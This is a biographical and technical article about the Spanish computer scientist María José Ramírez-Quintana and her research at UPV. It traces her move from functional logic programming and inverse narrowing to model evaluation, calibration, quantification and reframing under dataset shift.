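# María José Ramírez-Quintana: career and research at the Universitat Politècnica de València

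## Education, university posts and teaching

María José Ramírez-Quintana is a Spanish computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV). She is a Profesora Titular there, a tenured post roughly equivalent to associate professor, and secretary of VRAIN, the university's artificial intelligence institute. She began in logic programming in the early 1990s and turned to machine learning in the late 1990s. She now works mostly on evaluating how good trained models are and where they go wrong. Nearly all her papers are joint work, much of it with her UPV colleagues José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri.

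A logic programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. In most other programming languages, a program is a list of instructions. Suppose the facts are that one train runs from Valencia to Cuenca and another from Cuenca to Madrid. The rule is that a traveller can get from one town to another if a train runs directly between them, or if a train runs from the first town to a third from which the traveller can reach the second. If a user asks where a traveller from Valencia can go, the computer finds Cuenca and Madrid. It can use the same program to find which towns lead to Madrid, and the programmer doesn't have to write a procedure for either search.

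Machine learning goes the other way, from cases to rules. The user supplies examples, and the computer looks for a model that fits them and also works for new cases. A learning program might work out the rule about trains from enough pairs of towns, some marked as connected and some as not. When the result is a set of logical rules, researchers call this inductive logic programming, which combines her two fields.

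A model that fits its examples may still do badly on other cases, so someone has to test it. The usual first step is to hold back some cases whose answers are known and count how many the model gets right. That count can be misleading. If 50 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is right 95% of the time but misses everyone who is ill. Model evaluation deals with problems such as which mistakes matter most, whether a model's predicted probabilities are accurate, and whether a good score in one place will hold up in another.

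### From physics to computing

Ramírez-Quintana came to computing from physics. In an interview published in February 2026 (VRAIN, 2026), she said that she had always liked physics and mathematics because they let her understand precisely how and why things happen. While studying physics, she took some computing courses and caught "el gusanillo" (the bug), which eventually led her to a doctorate in computer science.

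The short biography printed with the interview confirms both degrees but gives no university or year for either, and no title or supervisor for the thesis. María Alpuente, a full professor in the same department, does not seem to have supervised it, although she co-wrote two logic programming papers with Ramírez-Quintana in 1992 and had herself moved from a physics degree to a doctorate in computer science. The list of supervised doctorates in her *Currículum vitae* (Alpuente, 2019) begins in 1996 and does not include Ramírez-Quintana.

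In the same document, Alpuente names four people jointly in charge of a teaching project that UPV funded from 1989 to 1993: Isidro Ramos, José H. Canós, M.J. Ramírez and Alpuente herself. The project covered formal methods in software engineering, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a program should do and proving that it does it. Its budget was 13.6 million pesetas, about €82,000. Ramírez-Quintana was therefore sharing responsibility for teaching at UPV by 1993 at the latest, around the time of her first papers.

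### Department, group, team and institute

Ramírez-Quintana's teaching post is in the Department of Computer Systems and Computation (DSIC). Her rank, Profesora Titular de Universidad, is permanent and one step below a full professorship (cátedra) in the Spanish system. Spain also classifies university posts by "area of knowledge", and hers is Lenguajes y Sistemas Informáticos (Languages and Computer Systems). This area covers much more than programming languages and can include researchers in machine learning.

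She belongs to the Extensions of Logic Programming (ELP) research group. Much of its work has little to do with machine learning. Three successive grants from the Valencian regional government, the first starting in 2011, supported the group's work on logic-based methods for secure and reliable software. Its news page has several items on a collaboration with the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington to find flaws in the protocols that computers use to communicate securely.

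DMIP is the team inside ELP that works on learning and evaluation. According to an older DMIP website, it began in 1997 and consolidated as a group in 2000. Its aim was to extend inductive logic programming to other declarative languages, in which the programmer describes the desired result rather than the steps to reach it, so the team grew out of ELP's own subject. Ferri says he joined in 1999. The older site, last updated in 2018, lists thirteen members, including Ramírez-Quintana. By then the team's interests had spread to data mining, decision support and the testing of machine intelligence.

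DMIP used to stand for Data Mining, Machine Intelligence and Inductive Programming, and now stands for Data, Machines, Intelligence and People. The new name omits inductive programming, the team's original purpose. Ramírez-Quintana told VRAIN that the team focuses mainly on evaluating machine learning and AI systems. The older site already had that emphasis, along with a continuing interest in models that people can read and understand.

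The groups are part of VRAIN, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the Valencian Government established as a university research institute through Decree 78/2021. A decree was necessary because a university research institute is a legal category in Spain, and a university cannot create one without the regional government. VRAIN reports more than 176 researchers in eight groups, which makes it one of the largest AI research centres in the country. ELP is one of the eight, so Ferri is correct to call DMIP a subgroup of VRAIN, and Ramírez-Quintana is also correct to place it within ELP.

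As Secretary General of VRAIN, she is responsible for institutional governance and for coordinating the institute's activities, in a leadership team of four under the director, Vicent Botti. She also sits on the scientific and technical committee, which according to VRAIN has thirteen members: the four officers, one representative for each of the eight groups, and one for the management staff. She is a member as an officer, and Salvador Lucas represents ELP. VRAIN's pages do not give the date of her appointment, but she cannot have held the post in the present institute before 2021.

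### Teaching

Her courses follow the two halves of her research. According to VRAIN, she teaches many subjects in programming languages and paradigms and in data analysis, across UPV's degrees in computer science and data science and several master's programmes. A paradigm here is a style of programming, such as giving instructions in order, composing functions, or stating logical rules as in the example of the trains. Students who know only one style tend to think all programming works that way, which is a reason to teach several side by side. UPV has done so for decades. Alpuente taught a third-year course in declarative programming there from 1995 to 2003, and since 2011 has taught a second-year course on languages, technologies and paradigms.

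Ramírez-Quintana has also been academic director of DSIC's master's degree in software systems engineering and technology (Ingeniería y Tecnología de Sistemas Software). VRAIN's biography does not say when. Alpuente lists courses in this degree from 2014 to 2019, and courses in a master's on software engineering, formal methods and information systems until the 2014–15 academic year. The newer degree appears to have replaced the older one. If so, Ramírez-Quintana was director in 2014 or later. Alpuente taught two courses in the newer degree, one on logical and algebraic foundations and the other a laboratory in which students program in more than one paradigm.

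Some of her teaching has been for people outside the university's degree programmes. With Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, another member of DMIP, she worked on "Machine Learning and Data Science", a course on the open online platform edX. With Lidia Contreras, also of DMIP, she took part in CiènciaLab, which UPV organises for pupils aged about 14 to 16, in the last two years of compulsory secondary school. The ELP Group reports both activities in undated one-line news items. Both probably date from around 2019, the year of the neighbouring items. Another item under her name is titled "Business Intelligence y el empleo", on jobs and business intelligence (the analysis of company data to guide decisions). This fits with the talks to professional audiences and the company projects listed in her biography.

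The textbook *Introducción a la minería de datos*, which she wrote with Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, is related to this teaching. Data mining is the search for useful patterns in large collections of data, and it takes many of its methods from machine learning. Ferri, as a co-author, calls the book one of the first on data mining in Spanish. A Spanish textbook makes the subject accessible to students and professionals who would struggle with a technical book in English.

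### The 2026 interview

VRAIN interviewed Ramírez-Quintana for a series on its women researchers marking the International Day of Women and Girls in Science. Asked why so few women study engineering subjects such as computing, she said she did not know exactly, but thought stereotypes might play a part. She also thought people might be equating computing with programming, which is an important part of the profession but not all of it. Much of her own work, for example, has involved evaluating models rather than writing software.

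On role models, she said that there are more women in AI than there used to be, but that they still need to be more visible. She also thought that the spread of digital technology into every area of life was encouraging more women to enter computing, data science and AI.

When asked in an interview with VRAIN what obstacles she had met as a woman, Ramírez-Quintana said she felt fortunate and could not remember any in her academic work. She was speaking only for herself, and she thinks stereotypes may keep other women from entering the field at all. She said she would choose the field again without a second thought, and she advises her daughter to pick a profession she really likes.

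## From logic programming to learning from examples, 1992–2006

Ramírez-Quintana's first papers were about getting more kinds of answers from programs made of rules. Her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists four from 1992 and 1993. One, written with Alpuente, applied logic and equations to database design. The other three, written with various combinations of Moreno Falaschi, J. Piris and A. Mora, dealt with negation, or how a program should answer when a user asks what is *not* the case.

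### Narrowing

All three negation papers belong to functional logic programming, which adds functions to logical rules. The rules about trains in the previous section can establish that one town is connected to another, but a function returns a value, as addition does. Two equations are enough to define addition if we write numbers by counting up from 0, so that s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2:

```
sum(0, Y) = Y
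sum(s(X), Y) = s(sum(X, Y))
```

The top equation means that 0 plus any number is that number. The bottom one means that we can add Y to the number after X by adding Y to X and then counting up one. To work out 1 + 1, the computer replaces sum(s(0), s(0)) with s(sum(0, s(0))), and then with s(s(0)), which is 2.

Narrowing does the same when part of the sum is unknown. Suppose a user asks which number plus 1 makes 2:

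```
sum(Z, s(0)) = s(s(0))
```

Z could be 0 or something larger, so the computer tries both. If Z is 0, the left side becomes s(0), which is 1 instead of 2, so this case fails. If Z is the number after some W, the left side becomes s(sum(W, s(0))), so W plus 1 must equal 1. Setting W to 0 works, so Z is 1.

Vidal Oriola's UPV doctoral thesis, *Análisis Semántico y Transformación de Programas Lógico–Funcionales* (1996), describes narrowing as ordinary rewriting with one operation changed. Rewriting fills in only the variables in the rule, while narrowing can also fill in those in the question. As Alpuente, Falaschi and Vidal point out in *Partial Evaluation of Functional Logic Programs*, a single mechanism can then run both functional and logic programs. However, the computer has to search, choosing which part of an expression to work on and which equation to use, and it may never stop. In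 the example above, a naive program would find the answer 1 and then keep trying larger numbers for ever.

### Answering "not"

Logic programs usually handle "not" by trying to prove the opposite. If the program can't prove that c is in the list [a, b], it treats "c is not in the list" as true. This works well until the question contains a variable. If the question is to find an X that is not in [a, b], the program proves that a is in the list, so the "not" fails and the program answers no, even though c would be a correct answer.

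One remedy is to postpone the question until another part of the program gives X a value. If none does, the computation gets stuck, which logic programmers call floundering. In *Negation in Conclog*, Jacquet avoids this with a constructive form of negation, in which negated questions produce answers just as positive ones do.

To find the values of X that are not in the list [a, b], constructive negation first finds the values that are, a and b. The computer then negates these answers and returns "X differs from a and from b", a condition the rest of the program can use. If a later step sets X to b, the computer rejects it at once, but if the step sets X to c, the computation continues. The method has trouble when the first step has infinitely many answers, because the computer can't negate them all one by one.

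Equations make this harder. The constants a and b differ because they are different names, but sum(0, s(0)) and s(0) are the same number even though they look different. To find which numbers plus 1 do *not* make 2, the computer has to solve the equation by narrowing before it can return "Z differs from 1". In *Conditional Narrowing with Constructive Negation*, Ramírez and Falaschi (1992) combined the two techniques for programs whose equations may have conditions, such as "the larger of X and Y is X, if X is at least Y". Piris and Ramírez-Quintana described an implementation in 1993. Mora, Piris and colleagues (1993) gave a one-page account of a working system in *A Prototype System for Equational Constructive Negation*.

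Negation in functional logic programming was a small field. Moreno-Navarro, in *Extending Constructive Negation for Partial Functions in Lazy Functional-logic Languages*, cited the 1992 paper and developed a related idea, in which the programmer adds a default rule for cases that the normal equations can't compute and the computer works out the conditions under which it applies. Sánchez-Hernández, of the Complutense University of Madrid, later wrote that negation had been studied widely in logic programming but not much in functional logic programming.

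dblp has no papers by Ramírez-Quintana from 1994 to 1997. She had not left, however: in September 1996 Vidal Oriola thanked her and Javier Piris as colleagues in UPV's logic programming and software engineering group. The bibliography is also incomplete, so the gap may be partly a gap in its coverage.

### Running narrowing backwards

Ramírez-Quintana turned to machine learning in the summer of 1998. According to DMIP's *Publications*, she and Hernández-Orallo presented versions of the same idea at three meetings in under six weeks, in Valencia, Manchester and A Coruña. dblp lists only the A Coruña paper, *Inverse Narrowing for the Induction of Functional Logic Programs* (Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana, 1998), which appeared in a volume co-edited by Falaschi.

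Hernández-Orallo's other papers from 1998 covered reinforcement learning, theory formation and a formal definition of intelligence. His 1999 doctoral thesis was about measuring what a reasoner gains from an inference. It seems likely that the interest in learning came from him and the use of narrowing from Ramírez-Quintana.

Their problem was to recover a program from examples of what it does. The user supplies positive examples, which are equations that the program must produce, and negative examples, which it must not produce. The user can also supply definitions, called background knowledge, that the new program may use. The computer looks for equations that, together with these definitions, yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A list of the positive examples would pass this test, so the computer also has to generalise.

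Take addition again, with 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2 as positive examples, and 1 + 1 = 1 as a negative one:

```
positive:  sum(0, s(0)) = s(0)
positive:  sum(s(0), s(0)) = s(s(0))
negative:  sum(s(0), s(0)) = s(0)
```

In the top example, s(0) appears on both sides. If the computer puts a variable Y in both places, it gets sum(0, Y) = Y, which is half of the definition of addition. It could also replace the remaining 0, giving sum(X, Y) = Y, but the negative example rules this out because it would make 1 + 1 equal to 1.

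The other half takes a backward step. Narrowing normally finds the left side of an equation inside an expression and puts the right side in its place. Inverse narrowing finds the right side and puts in the left. The result of 1 + 1 is s(s(0)), which contains s(0), and s(0) is also the right side of the example for 0 + 1. So the computer can replace it with sum(0, s(0)):

```
sum(s(0), s(0)) = s(sum(0, s(0)))
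```

It then generalises the equation by replacing the 0 in the first number on each side with X, and the second number with Y, which gives sum(s(X), Y) = s(sum(X, Y)). This is the missing rule, and the computer found it without being told that addition works by counting up. The rule is recursive, meaning that it defines an addition in terms of a smaller one, so two short equations cover every possible sum.

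Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana generalised the method in 1999 in *A strong complete schema for inductive functional logic programming*. Each step of narrowing makes two expressions match and then replaces one with another, so reversing it requires one operation that generalises and another that undoes a replacement. They proved that these operations can reach any program that could have generated the examples, but this doesn't guarantee that a computer will find the right one in reasonable time. The computer can usually generalise an example in several ways and combine pairs of equations in several more, so the number of candidates grows quickly. They also proposed restrictions to make the search manageable.

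In a doctoral thesis at the University of Rhode Island, McDonald (2018) later combined generalisation with inverse narrowing in a new learning algorithm, again to create recursive equations.

### The FLIP system

*The FLIP System* (Ferri-Ramírez, Hernandez-Orallo and Ramirez-Quintana, 1999) describes software that implements the method and that other researchers could download. On a 450 MHz Pentium III, FLIP learned the two rules of addition from ten positive and five negative equations in 0.99 seconds. It learned which numbers are even from three positive and two negative examples in 0.06 seconds. Given a definition of addition as background, it learned multiplication from five positive and five negative examples in 0.83 seconds.

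Most learning systems of this sort worked with relations, and many needed the user to declare which arguments were inputs and which were outputs. FLIP didn't need this, because a function already separates its inputs from its output. Functions also reduce the need for negative examples, because one positive equation, such as 1 + 1 = 2, excludes every other result. Ferri-Ramírez and colleagues report that FLIP could learn functions from positive examples alone, except functions that return only true or false. For these, a program that always returned true would fit all the positive examples.

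Some of the programs FLIP learned are correct but strange. In one run, it learned that "true or X" equals "false or true". The other rule it had learned makes this evaluate to true, but few people would write it that way.

The harder tests showed FLIP's limits. Learning to check whether one list is the end of another took 26 seconds, and learning one version of subtraction took 34. A small problem about fitting contact lenses took 6.26 seconds and produced nine rules. When the team left out the patient's age, FLIP needed only three rules and 0.19 seconds, about a thirtieth of the time. By default, FLIP stopped after ten rounds of its main search and limited narrowing to a depth of 19. The user also had to name the background functions that the new program should use, which is substantial help if choosing them is the difficult part.

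A 2001 extension let FLIP learn from examples that arrive one at a time, and the team tried it on small classification problems and loosely structured data. DMIP lists its main uses as writing and debugging programs, and data mining in small, highly structured documents. Ramírez-Quintana and Hernández-Orallo also applied the comparison with learning to software engineering, in papers such as "Software as Learning" and "Predictive Software". She returned to learning small programs from examples much later, when the team used such programs to clean data.

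### Working with Hernández-Orallo and Ferri

Ferri finished a master's degree at UPV in 1998 and joined the team in 1999. The first papers that dblp lists for all three of them date from 2000. He completed his doctorate in 2003 with a thesis on learning declarative models in more than one style. In a summary of the thesis, Ferri (2004) describes its aim as models that are accurate, that people can understand, and that have the lowest cost to build and use. The keywords include both functional logic programs and decision trees, so the thesis covers the team's change of direction.

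The three of them went on working together for decades. As of July 2025, dblp lists 17 journal articles and 49 conference and workshop papers by Ramírez-Quintana. Hernández-Orallo is a co-author of 15 of the articles and 41 of the papers, and Ferri of 15 and 37. Hernández-Orallo co-authored every journal and conference paper of hers that dblp lists from 1998 to 2016. These counts are slightly inflated because one of the articles has hundreds of authors and one workshop paper from 2005 appears twice. Even so, it is hard to separate her research after 1998 from theirs.

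In 2003 the three of them worked with Demis Ballis and Falaschi, an earlier collaborator, on finding errors in declarative programs, taking into account that some errors are more serious than others.

### SMILES and multi-trees

By 2001 the team was moving from programs to classifiers, mainly decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests. A tree for medical patients might split them by temperature, then split the feverish ones by age, and so on until each group gets a label. People can read a small tree and check whether it makes sense.

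The usual way to build a tree is greedy. At each point the computer compares the possible tests, keeps the one that looks best and discards the others. But a test that looks second-best at the top may lead to a better tree further down, which a greedy learner will never build.

The team's SMILES system (2001–2002) kept the rejected tests so that it could return to them later. The result is a multi-tree, a structure that contains many decision trees. If it keeps three possible tests at the top, each with two outcomes, and three possible tests below each outcome, it contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 trees, because each tree uses one test at the top and one for each of its two outcomes. Stored separately, these trees would need 81 tests, three per tree. The multi-tree needs only 21 because the trees share parts. With one more level, there are 2,187 trees, and the multi-tree holds 129 tests instead of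 15,309.

This idea probably grew out of the work on FLIP. In 2001 the three of them published a paper on learning functional logic programs with AND/OR trees, which have the same structure. At each point the computer needs only one of the alternative tests, but all the outcomes of that test.

The computer can search a multi-tree for one good tree, or it can let many of the trees vote. A group of models that vote is called an ensemble, and it is often more accurate than any of its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less if the members are alike, and trees that share most of their tests will often make the same mistakes. Memory is also a problem because, although sharing tests saves a great deal of it, the number of stored tests still grows with every level. In 2003 the team studied which of the rejected branches the system could do without.

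SMILES also took account of the cost of different errors, and users could give it more time to look for further solutions. According to its developers at DMIP, it outperformed earlier systems in many situations.

### Mimetic models

The team's ensembles were more accurate than single decision trees but harder to understand. A doctor can follow one tree, but not the votes of a hundred. The team cared particularly about this problem because it had started with programs that people could read.

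In 2003 Ramírez-Quintana, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Vicent Estruch proposed training one readable model to imitate the ensemble. The computer trains the ensemble on real cases, then invents new cases by choosing values at random. The ensemble labels these invented cases, and the computer trains a single decision tree on them. People can read the tree because it uses the original attributes, such as temperature and age, and it uses far less memory than the ensemble. The team tried this first with a popular data mining package and then with SMILES, and found that the single model performed nearly as well as the ensemble.

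Domingos had already developed a similar method, CMM, which runs the original learner again to recover the boundaries implied by an ensemble. It also aimed to produce one model that people could understand while keeping most of the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

Real labelled cases may be scarce, especially near the boundary between two classes, where the ensemble's classifications matter most, but a computer can invent as many cases as needed with little computation. Some invented cases will be impossible, such as a newborn baby with a driving licence, and the tree may waste branches on them. The tree will also copy the ensemble's mistakes, because it explains how the ensemble classifies cases, which isn't always correct.

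Ensembles are also hard to read. An ensemble can draw a complicated boundary between classes, which an ordinary decision tree has to approximate in steps because each test looks at one attribute. More steps make the approximation closer but the tree bigger, and a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to read than the ensemble. Pruning makes the tree readable again but less accurate. Ricardo Blanco-Vega, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana studied this trade-off in 2004. They then looked at how to imitate a model when the original data are no longer available, as might happen if a hospital inherited a system without the records used to train it. Blanco-Vega received a doctorate from UPV in 2007 with a thesis on extracting readable rules from black-box models.

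### Distance and generalisation

Over the same years, Estruch, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana studied how to reconcile two ways of learning from examples. One classifies a case by its distance from known examples, which works even for lists and graphs but gives no explanation. The other finds a general pattern that people can read. They also built decision trees that send each case to the nearest of several typical examples, and used them to sort web pages. Estruch's 2008 doctoral thesis developed the theory.

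## Predictions under changing conditions, 2007–2016

From 2007 Ramírez-Quintana, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo worked with Antonio Bella, who completed his doctorate at UPV in 2012, on using trained models to make decisions. Their first paper together applied simulation to a mailing campaign, and later ones dealt with sales at negotiable prices. For example, a seller might earn €100 from a sale at full price and €50 at a discount. If the customer has a 50% chance of buying at full price and an 80% chance at the discount, the full price earns more on average, €50 against €40. If the chance at full price is really 30%, the discount is better. To choose between the prices, the seller needs more than a ranking of customers from likely to unlikely. The model's probabilities must be accurate, even when the customers change.

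### Dataset shift

Suppose a clinic trains a model in winter, when half its patients have flu, to recognise the disease. The model catches 80% of the flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. In spring, the symptoms are the same, but only one patient in ten has flu. Out of 1,000 winter patients, the model flags 450, of whom 400 (89%) have flu. Out of 1,000 spring patients, it flags 170, of whom 80 (47%) have flu.

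Accuracy, the usual test score, rises from 85% to 89% in spring because the model is better at recognising patients without flu and there are more of them. Despite the higher score, a clinic that trusted the winter figures and treated everyone flagged would treat more people without flu than with it. *Quantification oriented learning based on reliable classifiers* traces such failures to an assumption behind most classification methods, that neither the proportion of cases in each class nor the typical inputs within each class will change.

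A new strain of flu that rarely causes fever would be a different problem, because it would change the link between symptoms and disease. Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2014) call this concept drift in *Aggregative quantification for regression* but do not address it. The clinic would need new labelled cases, since the 80% and 10% would no longer hold.

The mix of inputs can also change while the link stays the same. The clinic might see more elderly patients, while each combination of age and symptoms carries the same risk of flu as before. Researchers call this covariate shift. They use the term prior probability shift for a change in class shares, like the one in spring. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) treats these as the two most important types of dataset shift.

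### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Classifiers are often poorly calibrated, even when they choose the right class. A common fix is binning, which sorts cases with known outcomes by their estimated probability, divides them into groups, and replaces each estimate with the actual share of positives in its group. If 60 of 100 patients with estimates near 0.8 turn out to have flu, their estimates become 0.6.

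Binning uses only the estimated probability, so a child and an elderly patient who both start at 0.8 will both end at 0.6, even if the model overestimates the risk only in children. In 2009 Bella, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana proposed similarity-binning averaging. For each new case, this method finds the most similar earlier cases, comparing their attributes as well as their estimated probabilities, and averages their outcomes. The child might now get 0.5 and the elderly patient 0.7.

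Bella Sanjuán's doctoral thesis, *Model integration in data mining* (2012), describes the new calibration method as non-monotonic, so it can change the order of the cases. Ordinary calibration methods keep the order, so they can't correct a model that ranks children too high. But the new method requires the user to keep the earlier cases and choose a sensible measure of similarity, and a poor measure could spoil a correct ranking. Bella Sanjuán reports that the new techniques in the thesis either outperformed earlier ones or covered problems that nobody had studied.

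Calibration also matters when several models contribute to one decision. If one model gives cautious probabilities and another varies between 0.05 and 0.95 without good reason, the overconfident one will dominate their average. Calibrating each model first would help, but may not be enough. Suppose half of all patients have flu, and two calibrated models, using independent evidence, each give a patient a probability of 0.8. Their average is 0.8, but the probability given all the evidence is about 0.94, because each model's evidence multiplies the initially even odds by four, making them sixteen to one.

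In *On the effect of calibration in classifier combination*, Bella Sanjuán, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues (2012) studied calibration before and after combining models, and recommended several arrangements rather than a single rule. The idea went back to a 2008 dissertation that Ramírez-Quintana, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo supervised. In that dissertation, Bella Sanjuán (2011) proposed calibrating related models separately and joining them by simulation, because the best decision for each problem may not be the best for the organisation as a whole.

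### Counting classes instead of labelling cases

A health authority ordering medicine needs to know how many people have flu, but not which ones. In 2005 Forman presented estimating such totals as a separate machine learning task, called quantification. A poor classifier can still quantify well if its mistakes cancel out. Bella and colleagues give the extreme case in their 2014 paper, where shuffling a good model's predictions among the cases makes most of the individual predictions useless but leaves the totals unchanged.

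A good classifier can also count badly. The clinic's model flags 17% of spring patients when only 10% have flu. Forman's adjusted count corrects this with the error rates from the old data:

```
estimated share = (share flagged - false alarm rate)
                  / (detection rate - false alarm rate)
```

For the clinic this is (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10%, which is right.

Counting labels discards information, because a patient with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010), in *Quantification via Probability Estimators*, worked with the probabilities instead. The simplest way is to average them over the new cases. Teaching slides from the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence, AEPIA (2025), credit this plain average to the 2010 paper, but note that it has the same biases as counting labels. The paper's main proposal was therefore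 a scaled average:

```
estimated share = (mean score on new cases - mean score on old negatives)
                  / (mean score on old positives - mean score on old negatives)
```

Suppose the old positives average 0.8, the old negatives 0.3 and the new cases 0.45. The plain average gives an estimate that 45% of the new cases are positive. The scaled average gives (0.45 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 30%. A group with 30% positives would average 0.45, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

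The plain average is too high because it still reflects the old data. If the model was calibrated on that data, 60% of the old cases must have been positive, because that is the only share at which the average score equals the share of positives. The true share has since halved to 30%, but the average score has fallen only from 0.60 to 0.45. If the share had instead risen to 90%, the plain average would be too low, at 0.75.

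In their 2014 paper, Bella and colleagues describe the 2010 results as a significant improvement over Forman's methods. The 2025 version of *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), a much larger comparison with more than five million runs, is less favourable. With two classes, no method beat all the others, but a leading group did significantly better on average. This group includes Forman's mixture model and his Median Sweep, which makes an estimate at every possible threshold and takes the median. It doesn't include the scaled average, so the advantage from 2010 doesn't seem to hold across a wider range of data. The scaled average is still in use, for example in the R package mlquantify, under the name Probabilistic Adjusted Classify and Count. According to R Documentation's *PACC*, users should supply calibrated scores, although the scaling itself only needs scores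 that average higher for positives than for negatives.

### When the correction fails

The scaled average works only if the old averages of 0.8 and 0.3 still hold. *An equivalence analysis of binary quantification methods* states this condition formally for the methods it covers: the class shares may change, but the distribution of inputs within each class may not. Suppose 30% of the new patients have flu, but their cases are milder and average only 0.6. The new mean is then 0.39, and the scaled estimate is 18%.

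Scaling has a more basic problem under covariate shift, when every combination of age and symptoms still carries the same risk. A model with correct probabilities then doesn't need scaling. If its average is 0.45, about 45% of the patients have flu, and the scaled estimate of 30% is wrong. AEPIA presumably means this type of problem when it calls the plain average optimal.

In their 2014 paper, Bella and colleagues assume that the probability of each outcome, given the inputs, stays the same. That assumption suits covariate shift, but the scaled average requires the distribution of inputs for each outcome to stay the same instead. In the clinic, the chance that a flagged patient had flu fell from 89% to 47% without any change in the disease. The new scores alone can't show which assumption holds, since a mean of 0.45 is compatible with both. The user needs to know something about why the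 data changed, or to have a few new cases with known outcomes. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* also makes the choice of technique depend on checking such assumptions.

Even under the right kind of shift, the formula is unreliable if the model barely separates the classes. An error of 0.02 in the new mean moves the estimate by 20 percentage points if the old averages are 0.55 and 0.45, but by only 4 if they are 0.8 and 0.3. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −10% for a new mean of 0.25 in the earlier example. Forman dealt with this in the adjusted count by clipping estimates to the range 0 to 1.

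### From shares to amounts

The 2014 paper extended quantification to regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. A company might want to know the average spending of a new group of customers, or how many will spend less than €20. Adding up individual predictions works badly because regression models tend to predict too few extreme values. Training usually penalises the square of each error, which favours predictions near the middle when the outcome is uncertain.

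In an example about birth weights, with some fictional details, the babies in a new group averaged 3.39 kg but the predictions averaged 2.98 kg. The predictions were also too close together, placing 93% of the births between 2.5 and 3.5 kg when the true figure was 48%.

Applying one correction to all the predictions didn't help much. Bella and colleagues got better results by dividing the old outcomes into groups and measuring the model's error in each, which let them correct high and low predictions differently. They also spread the predictions out to match the variation in the old data. They tested each method on 35 datasets with five regression techniques and 100 repetitions. The best version reduced the squared error in the estimated mean, relative to the variance, from 0.67 to 0.40. It beat simple averaging on 29 datasets, lost on 5 and tied on 1.

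These tests favoured the correction somewhat. The team chose the correction's strength after trying different values on ten of the same datasets, and created every shift by picking test cases with high outcomes more often. This keeps the typical inputs for each outcome the same, as the scaled average requires, so the tests give little evidence of how the method would perform under covariate shift.

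### Retraining or reframing

Sometimes a model predicts a number but the user needs a yes or no. *Binarised Regression Tasks* (2015) gives the example of an estate agent who wants to offer each house only to customers who can get a large enough mortgage. The cutoff is the price of the house, so it changes from one house to the next. Ramírez-Quintana wrote the paper with Hernández-Orallo, Ferri, Nicolas Lachiche of the University of Strasbourg and Adolfo Martínez-Usó of UPV.

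The agent could retrain for each house. For a house at €200,000, this means marking every past customer as able or unable to borrow that much and training a new classifier. Alternatively, the agent could train one regression model to predict the largest mortgage each customer can get, then compare its predictions with each house's price. Reusing the same model in this way is called reframing. It takes less computing than retraining, and the agent doesn't have to keep the old data. Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues, not including Ramírez-Quintana, developed reframing as a general approach in "Reframing in context" (2016), which DMIP lists among the team's publications.

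To compare the two approaches, the team plotted the share of wrong decisions at each cutoff. For a reframed model, the area under this curve equals a familiar measure, the mean absolute error. Take a case with a true value of 7 and a prediction of 4. At a cutoff of 3, both numbers are above it, so the decision is right. At 8 both are below, and it is right again. The decision is wrong at every cutoff between 4 and 7, a stretch of length 3, which is exactly the size of the error. Averaging over all n cases gives the general result, where Q(c) is the share of wrong decisions at cutoff c:

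```
area = ∫ Q(c) dc = (1/n) × sum of |true value - prediction|
```

The paper illustrates this with six cases whose errors add up to 16, so the mean absolute error is about 2.67. The true and predicted values run from 3 to 16, a range of 13. If the user picks a cutoff at random in that range, the chance of a wrong decision about a random case is 2.67 / 13, or about 21%. With retraining, the area is the average error of the whole series of classifiers, so it is still useful for comparison.

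Treating all cutoffs as equally likely is often unrealistic. In the team's data on 799 American houses, three quarters of the prices were below $300,000, but the plot ran to about $1 million, so most of the plot covered few houses. The team drew another curve that uses the actual values as cutoffs and gives each case equal weight. The area under this curve is the chance that one case's true value falls between another case's predicted and true values. Always predicting the median gives an area of about 0.25, a useful baseline.

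On the house data, retraining did slightly better. Its best method, which uses the most similar known cases, had an area of 0.076, against 0.088 for the best reframed model. When the team cut the training data from 67% of the houses to 10%, the retrained decision trees became much worse, while the reframed trees stayed fairly stable. Converting prices to yes or no loses information, and a very high or low cutoff leaves few examples on one side.

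In tests on 20 datasets, no method was best overall. Reframing was competitive on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, while retraining was generally better on larger ones but required more computing. The learning technique also mattered. On a dataset of 321 cases, decision trees had an error area of 0.90 with reframing and 1.81 with retraining. On one of 1,650 cases, linear methods had an error area of 3.00 with reframing and 1.06 with retraining. The team also tried switching to whichever model had done best near each cutoff, but this was no more reliable than choosing a single model.

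### Context in the data mining process

The work on retraining and reframing raised the question of when a project team should start planning for changes. CRISP-DM, a widely used industry standard from the late 1990s, divides a data mining project into six stages: understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. If the team doesn't consider changing conditions until deployment, it may already have chosen an unsuitable model or discarded data it needs for retraining.

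Ramírez-Quintana and colleagues presented an extended version, the Context-Aware Standard Process for Data Mining (CASP-DM), at a conference in Luxembourg in 2016, and eight of them published a fuller account in 2017. CASP-DM keeps the six stages but adds required outputs to cover changes of context and the reuse of models. The estate agent, for example, would record at the start that the cutoff will vary from house to house, then choose and test a model over the whole range of likely prices.

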